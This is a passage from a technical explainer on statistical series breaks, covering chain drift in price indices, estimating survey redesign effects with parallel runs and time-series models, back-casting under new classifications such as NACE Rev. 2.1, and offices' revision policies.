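The splices so far join two long series at one point. Price statisticians make joins regularly, because the basket of goods behind a price index goes out of date. *Chain-linking* means measuring price changes over short periods, each with its own recent basket, and multiplying the results. If prices rise by 2 percent in one year using that year's basket and by 3 percent in the next using a newer one, an index that starts at 100 rises to 100 × 1.02 × 1.03 = 105.06. Each link compares the prices of the same goods at two dates, but no single basket covers the whole index, and after enough links the first and last baskets may have nothing in common.

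This can go badly wrong when prices rise and fall. Suppose a shop sells coffee and tea at £1 a packet, ten packets of each a month. In the second month it halves the price of coffee and sells fifty packets, while tea stays the same. In the third month all prices and sales return to where they began. A Laspeyres index, the most common kind, takes the basket from the earlier month of each link and asks how its cost has changed:

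first link = (10 × 0.50 + 10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 10 × 1) = 15/20 = 0.75

second link = (50 × 1 + 10 × 1) / (50 × 0.50 + 10 × 1) = 60/35 = 1.714

chained index = 100 × 0.75 × 1.714 = 128.6

A direct comparison of the first and third months gives 100, as it should. The chained index is too high because coffee made up half of spending when its price fell but 71 percent when its price rose again. Statisticians call this *chain drift*, and it accumulates. After six such sales the index would be about 452, even though coffee would still cost £1.

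More balanced formulas are not immune. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of two versions of each link, one with the earlier basket and one with the later. Chessa (2023), in *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time*, notes that it is the only two-period formula to pass all twenty tests in the international manual on consumer prices. In the example above it does return to 100. But suppose that customers have stocked up, so that the shop sells only two packets of coffee in the third month and goes back to ten in the fourth. The two links in which prices change are then

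first link = √(15/20 × 35/60) = 0.661

second link = √(60/35 × 12/11) = 1.368

and the chained index ends at 90.5. This time the price increase counts for too little, because hardly anyone was buying coffee when it happened.

An office can avoid drift by comparing every month directly with a fixed starting month, but that month's basket gradually goes out of date. It can also use the Jevons index, the geometric mean of the price ratios, which doesn't use quantities. In the example, the Jevons links are √0.5 and √2, which multiply to exactly 1. The index stays free of drift as long as every product has a price in every month, but it gives every product the same weight, however little of it is sold.

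The Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP), which the European Central Bank (ECB) uses to assess its monetary policy, is also a chain index, but it has only one link a year. According to *Compilation of the HICP weighting pattern for the year 2025*, from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, each year's prices are compared with those of the previous December, and the weights have to represent the previous year's spending. A coffee promotion in March therefore cannot change the weights in April. The drawback is that the index depends heavily on December prices.

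### A bad month for a join

Dietrich, Eiglsperger and colleagues (2021), in *Chain linking over December and methodological changes in the HICP*, published by the ECB, describe what happens when statisticians improve a method and the new series behaves differently in the linking month. As a simplified example, suppose that an old index for package holidays stood at 100 throughout 2014. A new method follows the seasons better and gives 80 in winter and 120 in summer, averaging 100 over the year. Holiday prices are the same in 2015 as in 2014.

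In December 2014 the old index is at 100 and the new one at 80, so the office multiplies the new series by 100/80 = 1.25. The average for 2015 is then 125. Holidays appear to have become 25 percent more expensive, but the only change is that the seasonal pattern is now visible. In 2016 the annual rate returns to zero because both years use the new method, but the index stays 25 percent too high compared with 2014.

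The German price index for package holidays had a similar break. Eiglsperger (2019), in *A new method for the package holiday price index in Germany*, explains that the old method used different weights for summer and winter. In January 2019 statisticians switched to weights that stay fixed all year, and they estimated the prices of winter trips in summer, and of summer trips in winter, from the trips people were taking at the time. The new index rises more in summer and falls more in winter. They recalculated it back to January 2015 but left 2014 on the old method, so annual rates for 2015 compared index values calculated by different methods.

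Holidays are a small part of household spending, yet the effect reached the headline figures. Eurostat's *Improved calculation of HICP special aggregates and German package holidays methodological change* (2019) gives the revisions to annual inflation, in percentage points:

| | During 2015 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, all items | −0.2 to +1.2 | −0.2 to +0.3 |
| Euro area, all items | 0.0 to +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.1 |

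Eiglsperger warns that the revision distorts the picture of several successive years of low underlying inflation (inflation excluding food and energy). He suggests taking annual rates up to December 2015 from the old index and later ones from the new index, so that each rate compares two values of the same index. This works because the old index continued through 2015, which provides the overlap. However, the result is a series of inflation rates rather than a price index, because the HICP applies its weights to price levels, not growth rates.

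The office could also link on the average for a whole year instead of on December. In the simplified example, both methods average 100 over 2014, so the office would leave the new series as it is, and average prices in 2015 would correctly match those in 2014. The discrepancy would then appear between December 2014 and January 2015, when the index would drop from 100 to 80. When the seasonal patterns differ, no single multiplier can preserve both the monthly change at the join, as linking on December does, and the change from one year to the next, as linking on the annual average does.

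Statistics Netherlands' *Revision HICP 2025* (2026) reports a recent change in the same category, with new methods for package holidays and holiday parks. Under the old method, the last price of a skiing holiday stayed in the index through the summer. The office recalculated every month of 2025 while keeping the year's average the same. This shifted the months relative to one another without changing average inflation for 2025.

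A multiplier cannot fix some breaks. In the same 2019 release, Eurostat began building its food categories from a finer classification. "Unprocessed food" shrank from 7.5 to 4.7 percent of the euro-area basket for 2017, as the rest moved to processed food, and its annual inflation rates changed by between −0.9 and +1.8 percentage points. Eurostat recalculated the series only from January 2017. Scaling the earlier figures could make them meet the later ones at the join, but they would still cover the prices of a wider group of foods.

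### Comparing many months at once

The coffee example matters more now that shops send statistical offices their sales records. Chessa expected such records to cover more than 40 percent of the Dutch consumer price index, by weight, during 2023. The records show the weekly quantity sold of every product, so an office could update its basket every month, but this would fully expose its index to chain drift.

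*Multilateral* indices are one answer. Economists developed them to compare prices between countries, where no country has a natural claim to be the base. Applied to time, they use the data from a whole window of months, commonly thirteen, to give every month a price level. The index between any two months is the ratio of their levels:

index from s to t = (level of t) / (level of s)

When a comparison of January with March is chained through February, February's level appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Direct and chained comparisons within the window therefore always agree, however shoppers behave.

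The GEKS method, named after its inventors' initials, calculates each month's level by averaging two-period indices over all the months in the window. For the four months in which customers stocked up on coffee, GEKS with Fisher indices puts the last month at 100, whereas the chained Fisher index ended at 90.5. GEKS still puts the third month at 97.5, although both prices were the same as in the first, because that month's unusual sales figures affect its level. But they no longer carry over into the following months.

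When the next month's data arrive, the office moves the window forward by one month and recalculates every level in it. Because the data have changed, the levels for past months change slightly. If the office does not want to revise published figures, it has to attach the newest month to the existing series. The old and new thirteen-month windows share twelve months, and the office could join them at any of these.

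Chessa gives a numerical example. The first window puts month 1 at 0.905 and month 12 at 1.095, with month 0 as 1. The second window, which starts from month 1, puts month 12 at 1.212 and month 13 at 1.290. Joining at month 1 or at month 12 gives

at month 1: 0.905 × 1.290 = 1.168

at month 12: 1.095 × (1.290 / 1.212) = 1.166

Both joins are ratio splices. Joining at month 1 reproduces the new window's annual price rise of 29.0 percent but gives a latest monthly rise of 6.6 percent instead of 6.4. Joining at month 12 reproduces the monthly rise but gives an annual rise of 28.8 percent. The 0.2-point difference is small, but the office has to make this choice every month, and each result becomes part of the series that the next month is joined to.

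Chessa compared many such rules on sales data for a broad range of products. With a 25-month window, joining at the most recently recalculated index for six months earlier kept both the price level and annual inflation free of drift for the whole basket. Windows of 13 months also did very well. Joining at the published figure for a year earlier gave accurate annual rates but sometimes inaccurate monthly ones, as in the small example. Averaging over all the possible joins also worked well, though the limited length of the window could affect the result. Choosing the best join each month brought little further improvement, so an office can settle on a simple rule in advance instead of deciding each month which version of inflation to publish.

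## Estimating the size of a break and recalculating the past

De la Fuente and Prados de la Escosura had to guess how the gap between two series had built up, but they took the gap in the overlap year as given. When the figures come from a survey, the size of that gap is also an estimate. A statistical office that plans a redesign can measure the gap by running the old and new surveys at the same time, or try to infer it afterwards from the shape of the series. Sometimes it can also recount the individual answers behind the old figures under the new rules.

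### Two surveys in the same months

A parallel run of a survey is an experiment. The office draws a random sample of addresses and assigns each one at random to the old or the new survey. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, describe the answers with a simple model. Under survey k, person i gives

answer = uᵢ + bₖ + random error

where uᵢ is the person's true value and bₖ is the systematic error of that survey. Random assignment makes the average of uᵢ the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the difference between the two averages estimates

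break = b(new) − b(old)

The true values drop out, so the result cannot show which survey is closer to the truth, as with the Tanzanian questionnaires.

Interviewers make the experiment harder to run. If each interviewer uses only one questionnaire, a persuasive interviewer's results look like an effect of the questionnaire, and precision depends more on the number of interviewers than on the number of respondents. If each uses both, they may mix the two up. Dutch researchers proposed a compromise in which two neighbouring interviewers share a district and the office randomly assigns each address in it to one interviewer and one survey, though the interviewers then have to travel slightly further.

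The office also has to keep the new survey unchanged during the parallel run, because any improvement would make the estimate out of date. The estimate gives only the combined effect of all the changes. To separate the effect of a new questionnaire from that of online interviewing, for example, the office would also have to test combinations of the old and new methods, with fewer people in each group.

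If both groups are simple random samples and answers vary between people with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the break is

σ × √(1/n(old) + 1/n(new))

The size of the smaller group therefore has the most effect on how precisely the break can be estimated. When Statistics Netherlands tested a new crime survey in 2008, about 19,000 people answered the old version and 6,500 the new one. Splitting the same interviews evenly would have reduced the standard error of the estimated break by about 13 percent, but it would have cut the sample for the official figures by a third.

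To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a break at the usual 5 percent significance level, an office needs a standard error no larger than the break divided by 2.8 (the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80 percent chance). Australia's statistical office wanted to detect a break of 2.5 percent in the number of unemployed, or 19,500 people, so it needed a standard error of about 0.9 percent. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, that would require running both surveys at full size for 18 months. Detecting a break half as large would take about four times as much data.

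### The Dutch labour force survey in 2021

Statistics Netherlands redesigned its labour force survey in 2021 because of a European regulation. It began sampling people instead of households, drew its samples weekly instead of monthly, and concentrated telephone calls and home visits on groups with low online response rates. Each respondent is interviewed up to five times, three months apart. The office ran the old and new surveys in parallel for the first interview.

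The office had planned to collect data both ways only from October to December 2020 and then switch. *Transition plan redesign of the Dutch Labour Force Survey* explains that the budget and the number of field staff ruled out a large parallel run. But a lockdown prevented home visits in the first half of 2021, and a real jump in unemployment could have coincided with the switch, so the office kept the old survey going for another six months.

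The results, from van den Brakel's *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* (2022), are provisional, because they use data only up to October 2021:

| | Estimated break | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | +108,000 | 15,000 |
| Employed | +165,000 | 33,000 |
| Labour force (the sum of both) | +273,000 | 32,000 |

The old survey had found about 300,000 unemployed people, and the new one raised that number by more than a third. It raised the employment figure by less than 2 percent, from about 9 million.

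The monthly estimates of the break in unemployment ranged from 52,000 in December to 189,000 in January, each with a standard error of around 40,000. A chi-squared test, like the one metrologists apply to kilogram comparisons, gives 10.6 for the nine months. This is below the critical value of 15.5, so the estimates are consistent with a constant break. The three months originally planned would have given an estimate of 92,000 with a standard error of about 22,000. The extra six months made the estimate more precise and separated the break from the effects of the lockdown.

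Home visits had stopped in six of the nine months. The office estimated the effect of the missing visits from months in which interviewers did visit people. Van den Brakel considers the correction very small, and it left the unemployment break at 108,000, but it lowered the employment break from 204,000 to 165,000, a change of more than one standard error.

The break also affected age groups unevenly. People aged 15 to 24 account for 159,000 of the 165,000 additional workers and 42,000 of the additional unemployed. An office that raised past employment by the same percentage in every age group would get the total right but overstate the number of older workers.

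### The American prediction of 1994

The monthly US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which covers about 60,000 households. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new questionnaire and had interviewers use laptops. One reason for the new questionnaire was that the meaning of the old questions had changed, so the answers had drifted even though the wording stayed the same. Polivka and Miller (1998) note in *The CPS after the Redesign* that most people had once used "layoff" to mean a temporary loss of work, but by the late 1980s most used it to mean a permanent one.

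The Bureau of Labor Statistics had tested the new method since July 1992 on a separate sample about one-fifth the size of the regular one. The bureau reported that a comparison of the two samples' averages for 1993 suggested the redesign would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5. The published rate for that year was 6.8 percent.

In January 1994 the bureau switched the main survey to the new method and, until May, gave the old questionnaire to households in the parallel survey. If the new method added half a percentage point to the unemployment rate, the parallel survey should now have shown a lower rate than the main survey, but its rate remained higher.

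Polivka and Miller therefore estimated two effects. Let n be the effect of the new method and p an effect of belonging to the parallel survey, whichever questionnaire it used. The amount by which the parallel survey's rate exceeded the main survey's was then

before the swap: p + n

after the swap: p − n

Adding the two differences and halving the result gives p, and subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives n. Their full calculation also allowed for correlation between months, since many of the same households answered repeatedly. They estimated n at 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, and p at 0.41 points. The total, 0.49, is close to the original prediction, but most of it came from the parallel survey itself. The 95 percent interval for n runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, so the new method may have had no effect on the overall rate, and an effect of 0.45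 is very unlikely.

This calculation assumes that each method had the same effect before and after the swap. The data cannot prove this, but the alternatives are awkward. If there were no parallel survey effect and the old method's effect stayed the same, the new method would have had to raise measured unemployment by 0.49 points before January 1994 and lower it by 0.33 points afterwards. Polivka and Miller also cite a separate analysis, based on employers' records and unemployment insurance claims, that also put the effect at about 0.08 points, although that figure includes a change in the population weights.

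It is less certain why the parallel survey found more unemployment. It selected households using a crime survey's sample design and had its own supervisors. In group discussions, some supervisors reported that interviewers on the main survey had larger caseloads and so less time to pursue households that had not responded. People may also have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment (a Hawthorne effect). Randomly dividing one sample between the methods, with the same staff responsible for both halves, would have removed most of these differences. Without the swap, nobody could have separated their effects from that of the questionnaire.

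The overall unemployment rate hardly changed, but some of its components changed substantially. The new method multiplied the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over by about 1.7, probably in part because interviewers now asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job. It also raised the share of the unemployed who were counted as returning to the job market by almost 8 percentage points, from about 25 percent. A researcher could compare overall rates from before and after January 1994 with little adjustment, but could not do the same with these figures.

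### When there is no second survey

An office that cannot afford a parallel run can estimate the break from the published series with a structural time series model, which splits each observation into parts:

yₜ = Lₜ + Sₜ + βδₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the observed value in month t, Lₜ is a trend that can bend gradually, Sₜ is a seasonal pattern and eₜ is the remaining error. The variable δₜ is 0 before the redesign and 1 afterwards, so β is the size of the sudden, lasting step in the series at that date. Statisticians call βδₜ an *intervention* and treat β as the size of the break.

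They can do so only if nothing in the world made the series jump at the same moment. Harvey and Durbin used this model in 1986 to study the effect of Britain's seat-belt law on road casualties, so their β measured a real change. The equation and the calculation are the same for a survey redesign, where β is supposed to contain no real change. Deciding which reading applies requires knowledge from outside the series.

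Suppose that unemployment has been steady at 400,000 when an office introduces a survey that counts 50,000 more people as unemployed than the old one did. In the same month, a lockdown puts 60,000 people out of work. The published figure jumps to 510,000, and the model estimates β at about 110,000. When the office subtracts this from the new figures, it gets 400,000 again, so the adjusted series doesn't show the rise in unemployment caused by the lockdown. If unemployment had instead fallen by 50,000 that month, the two changes would have cancelled out, and the office would have concluded that the new survey had no effect and that unemployment had not changed.

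More data would not help if both changes last, because every later month's figure would include their sum. But if people lost their jobs gradually over a year, the trend could follow much of the rise, and β would be closer to the true break. The method is therefore riskiest when an abrupt event coincides with the redesign. Statistics Netherlands avoided this risk by keeping its old survey until the summer of 2021.

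Statistics Netherlands had taken that risk in 2005, when budget cuts forced it to change its crime survey without a parallel run. Interviewers began phoning people as well as visiting them at home, and the questionnaire changed. The estimated number of offences rose sharply, just when the government was trying hard to reduce crime. The office used the model for the first time to estimate the break, and lowered the new figures to the level of the old series. If crime had suddenly changed at the beginning of 2005, whether because of the policy or not, the correction would have removed that change as well. For later redesigns of this survey, the office paid for small parallel runs.

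A related series that the redesign does not affect can help separate the break from real change. For unemployment, this could be the number of people who claim benefits. If claims jump in the same month as the survey figure, the model can attribute part of the survey figure's jump to the economy. But if the government tightens the rules for benefits, the relation between claims and unemployment changes, and the model's estimate of the break may be wrong.

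Offices can also combine the two approaches. They use a small parallel run to give the model a first estimate of the break, which it then improves as new data arrive. Van den Brakel and colleagues simulated this for the Australian survey. The last column of the table gives the time the model needs to reach the required standard error of 0.9 percent:

| Parallel run | Standard error from the run alone | Months needed after the switch |
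|---|---|---|
| None | – | Never; levels off at about 1.2% |
| 18 months, new survey at 20% of normal size | 2.79% | 18 |
| 12 months, new survey at 50% | 1.98% | 12 |
| 18 months, new survey at 50% | 1.38% | 9 |

With a cheaper parallel run, users have to wait longer and the first estimate is likely to change more. In the simulation, the expected revision after a year was 5.8 percent in the second row of the table and 2.7 percent in the last. Even these results assume that the model describes the real movements of unemployment correctly, because the simulated data came from the model.

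The Dutch redesign of 2021 also combined the approaches. The parallel run covered only the first interview, and the model estimated the breaks in the four later interviews as they switched to the new design at three-month intervals. For the second interview, the estimate of the break in unemployment was unstable at first and then settled near 100,000, close to the parallel run's 108,000 for the first interview.

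### Carrying the break into the past

*Back-casting* means estimating what past figures would have been under the new definition or method. The simplest way is to adjust every earlier figure by the break measured at the changeover, either by adding the difference or, in a ratio splice, by multiplying by the ratio.

The choice between addition and multiplication can change a past estimate by as much as the break itself. At the time of the Dutch parallel run, the new survey found about 408,000 unemployed people where the old one found 300,000, a difference of 108,000 or 36 percent. For an earlier month in which the old survey had found 600,000, adding 108,000 gives 708,000, while multiplying by 1.36 gives 816,000. Multiplication, like any ratio splice, assumes that the old survey always missed the same share of unemployed people, while addition assumes that it always missed the same number.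 Nine months with fairly similar unemployment are not enough to tell which assumption is right. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplication for comparisons over long periods, but it also enlarges every past rise and fall.

Neither method is safe for percentages near 0 or 100. If the break added 4 points to a rate of 50 percent, adding 4 points to a past rate of 98 percent would give 102 percent. Van den Brakel and colleagues describe an adjustment proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the rate as a fraction. In this example, it would add only about 0.3 points at 98 percent.

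A better way is to recode the individual records, if they contain the necessary information. ISTAT, Italy's statistical office, could do this for some years but not for others, according to its *Italian Time Series Back Recalculation*. In January 2021 a European regulation changed the definition of employment, mainly for people absent from work for more than three months. The new definition included those on parental leave and no longer included those receiving lay-off allowances.

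ISTAT had added questions about such absences to its survey in January 2018. For the years 2018 to 2020, it could therefore reclassify each respondent and add up the results again. For 2004 to 2017 it did not have the answers, so it used the 36 months with figures under both definitions to fit a formula for each of 30 groups of people:

new figure = β₁ × old figure without its seasonal pattern + β₂ × seasonal pattern + β₃ × people on lay-off allowances + β₄ × people on leave

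Some groups needed only two or three of these terms. ISTAT then used the formulas to estimate the earlier months. This is better than applying a constant break, because the correction can grow in a recession, when more people receive lay-off allowances. ISTAT reports that the formulas fit almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate for 2004. Most people have the same status under both definitions, so the old figure alone predicts most of the new one. The formulas were also fitted to only three years of data, the last of which included the pandemic.

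### Converting one industry classification into another

When an industry classification changes, statistical offices back-cast in the same two ways. An office can give every firm in its old records a new industry code and recalculate the totals. If it cannot, it codes firms under both the old and new classifications for one year, which statisticians call *double coding*, and uses that year's figures to convert earlier totals to the new classification.

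Take an invented country with two old industries, publishing and computer services. A new classification replaces them with media and digital services. In 2025 publishing had a turnover of £100 million and computer services £50 million, and double coding shows where this turnover belongs:

| | To media | To digital services |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, £100 million | £80 million (80%) | £20 million (20%) |
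| Computer services, £50 million | £5 million (10%) | £45 million (90%) |

If P and C are the published turnovers of the old industries in an earlier year, the office can estimate

media = 0.8P + 0.1C

digital services = 0.2P + 0.9C

In 2015, publishing had a turnover of £110 million and computer services £20 million. The conversion gives £90 million for media and £40 million for digital services, and the total is still £130 million.

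But the publishers of 2015 may have done little digital business. Suppose that the digital share of publishing was really 5 percent in 2015 and rose by 1.5 percentage points a year, while the shares for computer services stayed the same. In 2020, when publishing had a turnover of £105 million and computer services £35 million, the share was 12.5 percent. The table compares the conversion with what the office would have found by recoding every firm:

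| Digital services, £ million | By conversion | By recoding firms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0% |
| 2020 | 52.5 | 44.6 | +18% |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 23.5 | +70% |

The error equals the publishing turnover multiplied by the change in the digital share since that year, so it grows as long as the share keeps moving in one direction. The conversion also understates the growth of digital services, putting it at 63 percent over ten years when it was 177 percent. Checking the total would not reveal the error, because every pound the conversion wrongly adds to digital services is taken from media.

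Van den Brakel and colleagues explain why such drift is normal. Offices usually introduce a new classification because the structure of the economy has changed, so they have good reason to doubt that the proportions were the same in the past. De la Fuente faced a similar problem with emerging activities, but here an office can address it by recoding the firms in a few old samples. If the office in the example recoded its 2015 sample, it would know the digital share at both ends of the period and could interpolate the years between.

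In mixed industries, fixed proportions also distort short-term movements, as they would for research spending in a recession. If only printed magazines decline in a given month, the conversion assigns part of the decline to digital services. *Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* (2009) studied this kind of conversion for monthly and quarterly business statistics when Europe last made a major change to its industry classification. It concluded that fairly simple methods gave reasonable approximations, but that the approximations were worse for mixed classes.

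### Europe's move to NACE Rev. 2.1

That classification, NACE, is changing again. European offices had used its second revision since 2008, and an update called NACE Rev. 2.1 began to apply in January 2025. Different statistics adopt it at different times, and the European Commission (2025) has since changed the schedule for some of them.

The transitional rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1840* (2024). They require much more overlap than back-casting:

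| What countries have to provide | Years |
|---|---|
| Business registers with both codes for each unit | 2025 |
| Many annual business statistics under both classifications | 2025 |
| Most short-term business statistics, such as production and sales, under both | 2025 to 2027 |
| Back-cast of statistics on global value chains, which describe how firms spread their production across countries | 2021 to 2023, due by 30 September 2029 |

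The back-cast is for information and methodological purposes only, so the figures that countries originally sent for those years remain authoritative. It is the only back-cast that the regulation's articles require, and it goes back only to 2021. Eurostat intends to publish past figures under NACE Rev. 2.1 for many other kinds of statistics and is planning this with the national offices, but the articles set no common starting year for them. Users who want comparable industry figures from, say, 2010 therefore have no general guarantee of getting them.

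Eurostat's guidance for the offices, the *Backcasting manual* (2025), describes methods that need registers with both the old and new codes for at least one year. The manual also covers the risk of revealing confidential data by publishing the same statistics under both classifications. If an old industry contains twelve firms and the corresponding new one contains eleven of them, anyone can subtract the new industry's published turnover from the old one's to find the twelfth firm's turnover.

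Giving every firm a new code is a large task, and some offices use artificial intelligence for part of it. *Nordic Approaches to AI Supported Economic Activity Classification* describes one procedure that began with fixed rules for the clear cases. A language model, with human oversight, then matched business descriptions to the definitions of the new industries. For firms still unresolved, a statistical model predicted a code from firms with known codes and other data, including employees' education. Experts coded some firms by hand, and some firms coded themselves.

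Mistakes at this stage affect the conversion proportions, and therefore every year of the back-cast. In the invented example, if the coding wrongly moved another 3 percent of publishing turnover to digital services in 2025, it would add £3.3 million to the 2015 figure for digital services. The error would be 14 percent of that industry's true size in 2015, compared with 5 percent in 2025.

Double coding in 2025 also doesn't directly cover firms that closed earlier. To back-cast 2021 to 2023, an office could give each firm in the old data its code from the 2025 register, but a firm that closed in 2022 may not have one. The office would have to classify that firm from old descriptions or use proportions from the firms that survived. If the firms that closed were mostly printers, those proportions would make the publishing industry of 2021 look more digital than it was.

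The short-term statistics have the advantage of three years of data under both classifications. If the digital share of publishing in the example rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 21.5 and then 23 percent, the office could see that it was growing by 1.5 points a year and extend that trend back to 2015. This would give the correct share of 5 percent, but only because the example assumes a steady rise. If publishers had moved online rapidly during the pandemic, the same three years would give the wrong share for 2015.

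## Revision policies: which published figures may change

When a statistical office recalculates past figures under a new method, it must decide whether to replace the figures it originally published. Replacing them gives users a consistent history, but people have already used the old figures to set pensions, rents and interest rates, and they cannot reopen all of those decisions. Statistical offices therefore decide in advance which figures may change and under what circumstances.

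### Routine, major and unscheduled revisions

In 2023 Eurostat adopted a general policy with three classes of revision:

| Class | Typical cause | What users learn beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Fuller data from member countries, or updated seasonal adjustment | The timing, since countries usually send data to an agreed schedule |
| Major | A new census, new index weights, or a change in definitions or classifications | The date, a warning of considerable changes and, if possible, their likely size |
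| Unscheduled | Usually an error | Nothing |

Eurostat publishes files for each field of statistics that describe the revision policy and how it works in practice. Under additional rules for errors, it corrects significant ones, such as a mistake in a headline figure, without delay, and lesser ones within 30 working days. If the error was in a news release, the corrected version carries an explanation and the label "revised".

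Major revisions matter most for comparisons over time. The CMFB, a committee of European statisticians and central bankers, notes that statistical offices often combine several changes in one major revision every five to ten years and apply them to a number of earlier years (CMFB, 2007). Such a revision can change the whole assessment of an economy. Under Statbel's *Revision policy*, the Belgian statistical office responds to a change of method, where possible, by either recalculating the series or publishing results for an overlap period so that users can recalculate it themselves.

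### National accounts and the American price index

European countries make a major revision of their national accounts every five years. The figure for GDP in 2010 is therefore never quite final, but if the recalculation goes back that far, users can compare it with the latest figure on roughly the same basis.

By contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats each month's US consumer price index (CPI) as final when it is first published, and does not revise earlier figures when it improves its methods. Social Security pensions and payments under many private contracts rise with the index, so revising it would raise questions about money already paid. For example, if the bureau decided today that inflation in 1979 had been lower than it reported, it would be unclear whether pensioners owed money back.

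The Bureau of Labor Statistics is reluctant to correct even plain errors. In 2000 one of its analysts noticed that the software lowered a flat's adjusted rent both when the flat gained central air conditioning and when it lost it. According to *Revisions in January to August 2000 CPI Data* (2000), the bureau corrected eight months of figures, which raised inflation since December 1999 from 2.6 to 2.7 percent. This was its first revision of the national all-items index since 1974. It left the errors in the 1999 figures because they were too small to justify republication.

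Britain's Office for National Statistics is stricter still, and corrects errors in its consumer price indices only from the next month onwards. Suppose the correct index is 100 in February, 101 in March and 102 in April, but the office publishes 101.5 for March. April's figure will be right, so prices will seem to have risen by 1.5 percent and then by 0.5 percent, instead of by about 1 percent each month. The error will also affect the annual rate the following March. If prices have really risen 3 percent over the year, the published rate will be 2.5 percent, because the office calculates it from the uncorrected 101.5. The office accepts this to avoid financial and legal disputes.

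Since 1999, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published a separate series for researchers that estimates what inflation would have been since 1978 if the bureau had used today's methods throughout, according to its *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*. Stewart and Reed (1999), in *Consumer Price Index research series using current methods, 1978–98*, found that prices rose by 141.2 percent between December 1977 and December 1998 in the research series, compared with 163.9 percent in the published index. A monthly payment of $1,000 would have grown to $2,639 if linked to the published index, but to $2,412 if linked to the research series.

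The two series differ most in the early years. Until 1983 the CPI measured homeowners' costs by house purchases and mortgage interest, and since then it has used the rent their homes would fetch. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, inflation in 1979 was 13.3 percent in the published index and 10.7 percent in the research series. In 1982 it was 3.8 percent in the published index and 5.0 percent in the research series. Inflation therefore fell by 9.5 percentage points over those three years in the published index, but by 5.7 when measured on a consistent basis. An economist who used the published index to study how fast inflation can fall would also be measuring the change in the treatment of housing.

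The research series is a back-cast and has the weaknesses of that method. Stewart and Reed could not recalculate from the original prices, partly because the early ones no longer existed. They adjusted clothing prices back to 1978 using a study of six months in 1991, and left out improvements in method whose past effect they could not estimate, such as a new way of pricing hospital services. These compromises are reasonable in a research tool, but they would be hard to defend if someone's pension depended on them.

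The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes versions of the CPI that it does revise. It recalculates the seasonally adjusted figures for up to five years, and *Seasonal Adjustment in the CPI* advises against using them in contracts that raise payments as prices rise.

### Keeping old versions

A *vintage* is a series as it stood on a given publication date. An office that keeps its vintages can arrange them in a table with a row for each publication date and a column for each period. Each row shows the estimates available on that date, and each column shows how the estimate for one period changed. *Revisions Analysis* calls such a table a real-time dataset, or a revision triangle because later rows cover more periods. Eurostat publishes these tables for GDP growth, starting with the first quarter of 2012 for the euro area and the first quarter of 2017 for the EU, according to *Data revisions*.

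Vintages let critics judge a past decision fairly. In January 2023 the seasonally adjusted American CPI showed that prices had fallen by 0.1 percent in December. On 10 February the bureau updated its seasonal factors, and the fall became a rise of 0.1 percent, as reported in investingLive's *US December CPI revised to +0.1% m/m from -0.1%*. The annual inflation rate did not change, because the bureau calculates it from the unadjusted index. Sheehan (2023), in *Annual CPI revisions show inflation slightly higher at year-end 2022*, thought the higher year-end figures slightly strengthened the case for keeping interest rates high. Anyone who argued for lower rates at the start of February was working from a figure that showed falling prices, which a critic would not find in today's series.

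Users have to be careful not to mix vintages. If someone took Nigeria's 2012 GDP from the accounts before the change of base year and its 2013 GDP from the new accounts, the economy would appear to have almost doubled in a year.

### The case for a visible break

*Long time series issues in the EU national accounts* (Kuhnert 2006), a paper that Eurostat submitted to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), argues that a statistical office sometimes should not try to recalculate past figures under a new method, because the results may not be believable. Users want long series and tend to disregard warnings about quality, so a gap can do less harm than misleading figures. Kuhnert's clearest cases are Germany and the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe, where the political and statistical systems changed so fundamentally that recalculated figures may not mean much.

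Leaving a gap also lets users decide how to treat the break. With the old series, the new series and a note of the break, they can join the two series under any assumption or keep them separate. If they have only the joined series, they cannot undo the office's assumption and may not know it made one.

But gaps also cause problems. Kuhnert puts the minimum for serious analysis of quarterly data at about fifteen years, long enough to cover two economic cycles. If an office publishes a shorter series, users will probably join the old and new figures themselves, knowing less than the office does about what changed. Eurostat did not always follow the advice either. When some countries' revised accounts did not go back to 1995, it usually extended them with a ratio splice. Kuhnert concedes that this is a "quick-and-dirty" solution, and says its modest quality was part of the reason for not going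 back further.

The Dutch central bank, DNB, publishes some tables with the breaks left in and others with the breaks removed. According to its *Breaks*, DNB usually removes them with a ratio splice, after which the parts of a table may no longer add up to the total. The splice would also inflate events of known size. If a bank had sold €5 billion of mortgages before a break of 10 percent, the adjusted series would show a sale of €5.5 billion, so DNB takes such sales out before adjusting the series. Publishing both versions is more work, but it lets users check one against the other.

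### A flawed formula in a bond contract

The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows what can happen when a statistical office leaves its method unchanged as well as its published figures. The history comes from Holgate (2022), the High Court judgment in *R (BT Pension Scheme Trustees and others) v (1) UK Statistics Authority*.

To combine the prices of similar items, the RPI uses the Carli formula, which is the ordinary average of the price ratios. Most other indices now use the Jevons formula. The ordinary average of a set of positive numbers is never lower than their geometric mean, so Carli never gives a lower result than Jevons. Suppose that coffee is at half price when one annual link of the index ends and back at full price when the next one ends, while tea stays the same:

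Carli: (0.5 + 1)/2 × (2 + 1)/2 = 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125

A chained Carli index would show a 12.5 percent rise even though both prices are back where they started, whereas a Jevons index would show no change. By 2012 the UK was the only one of 28 European countries still using the Carli formula in a national price index.

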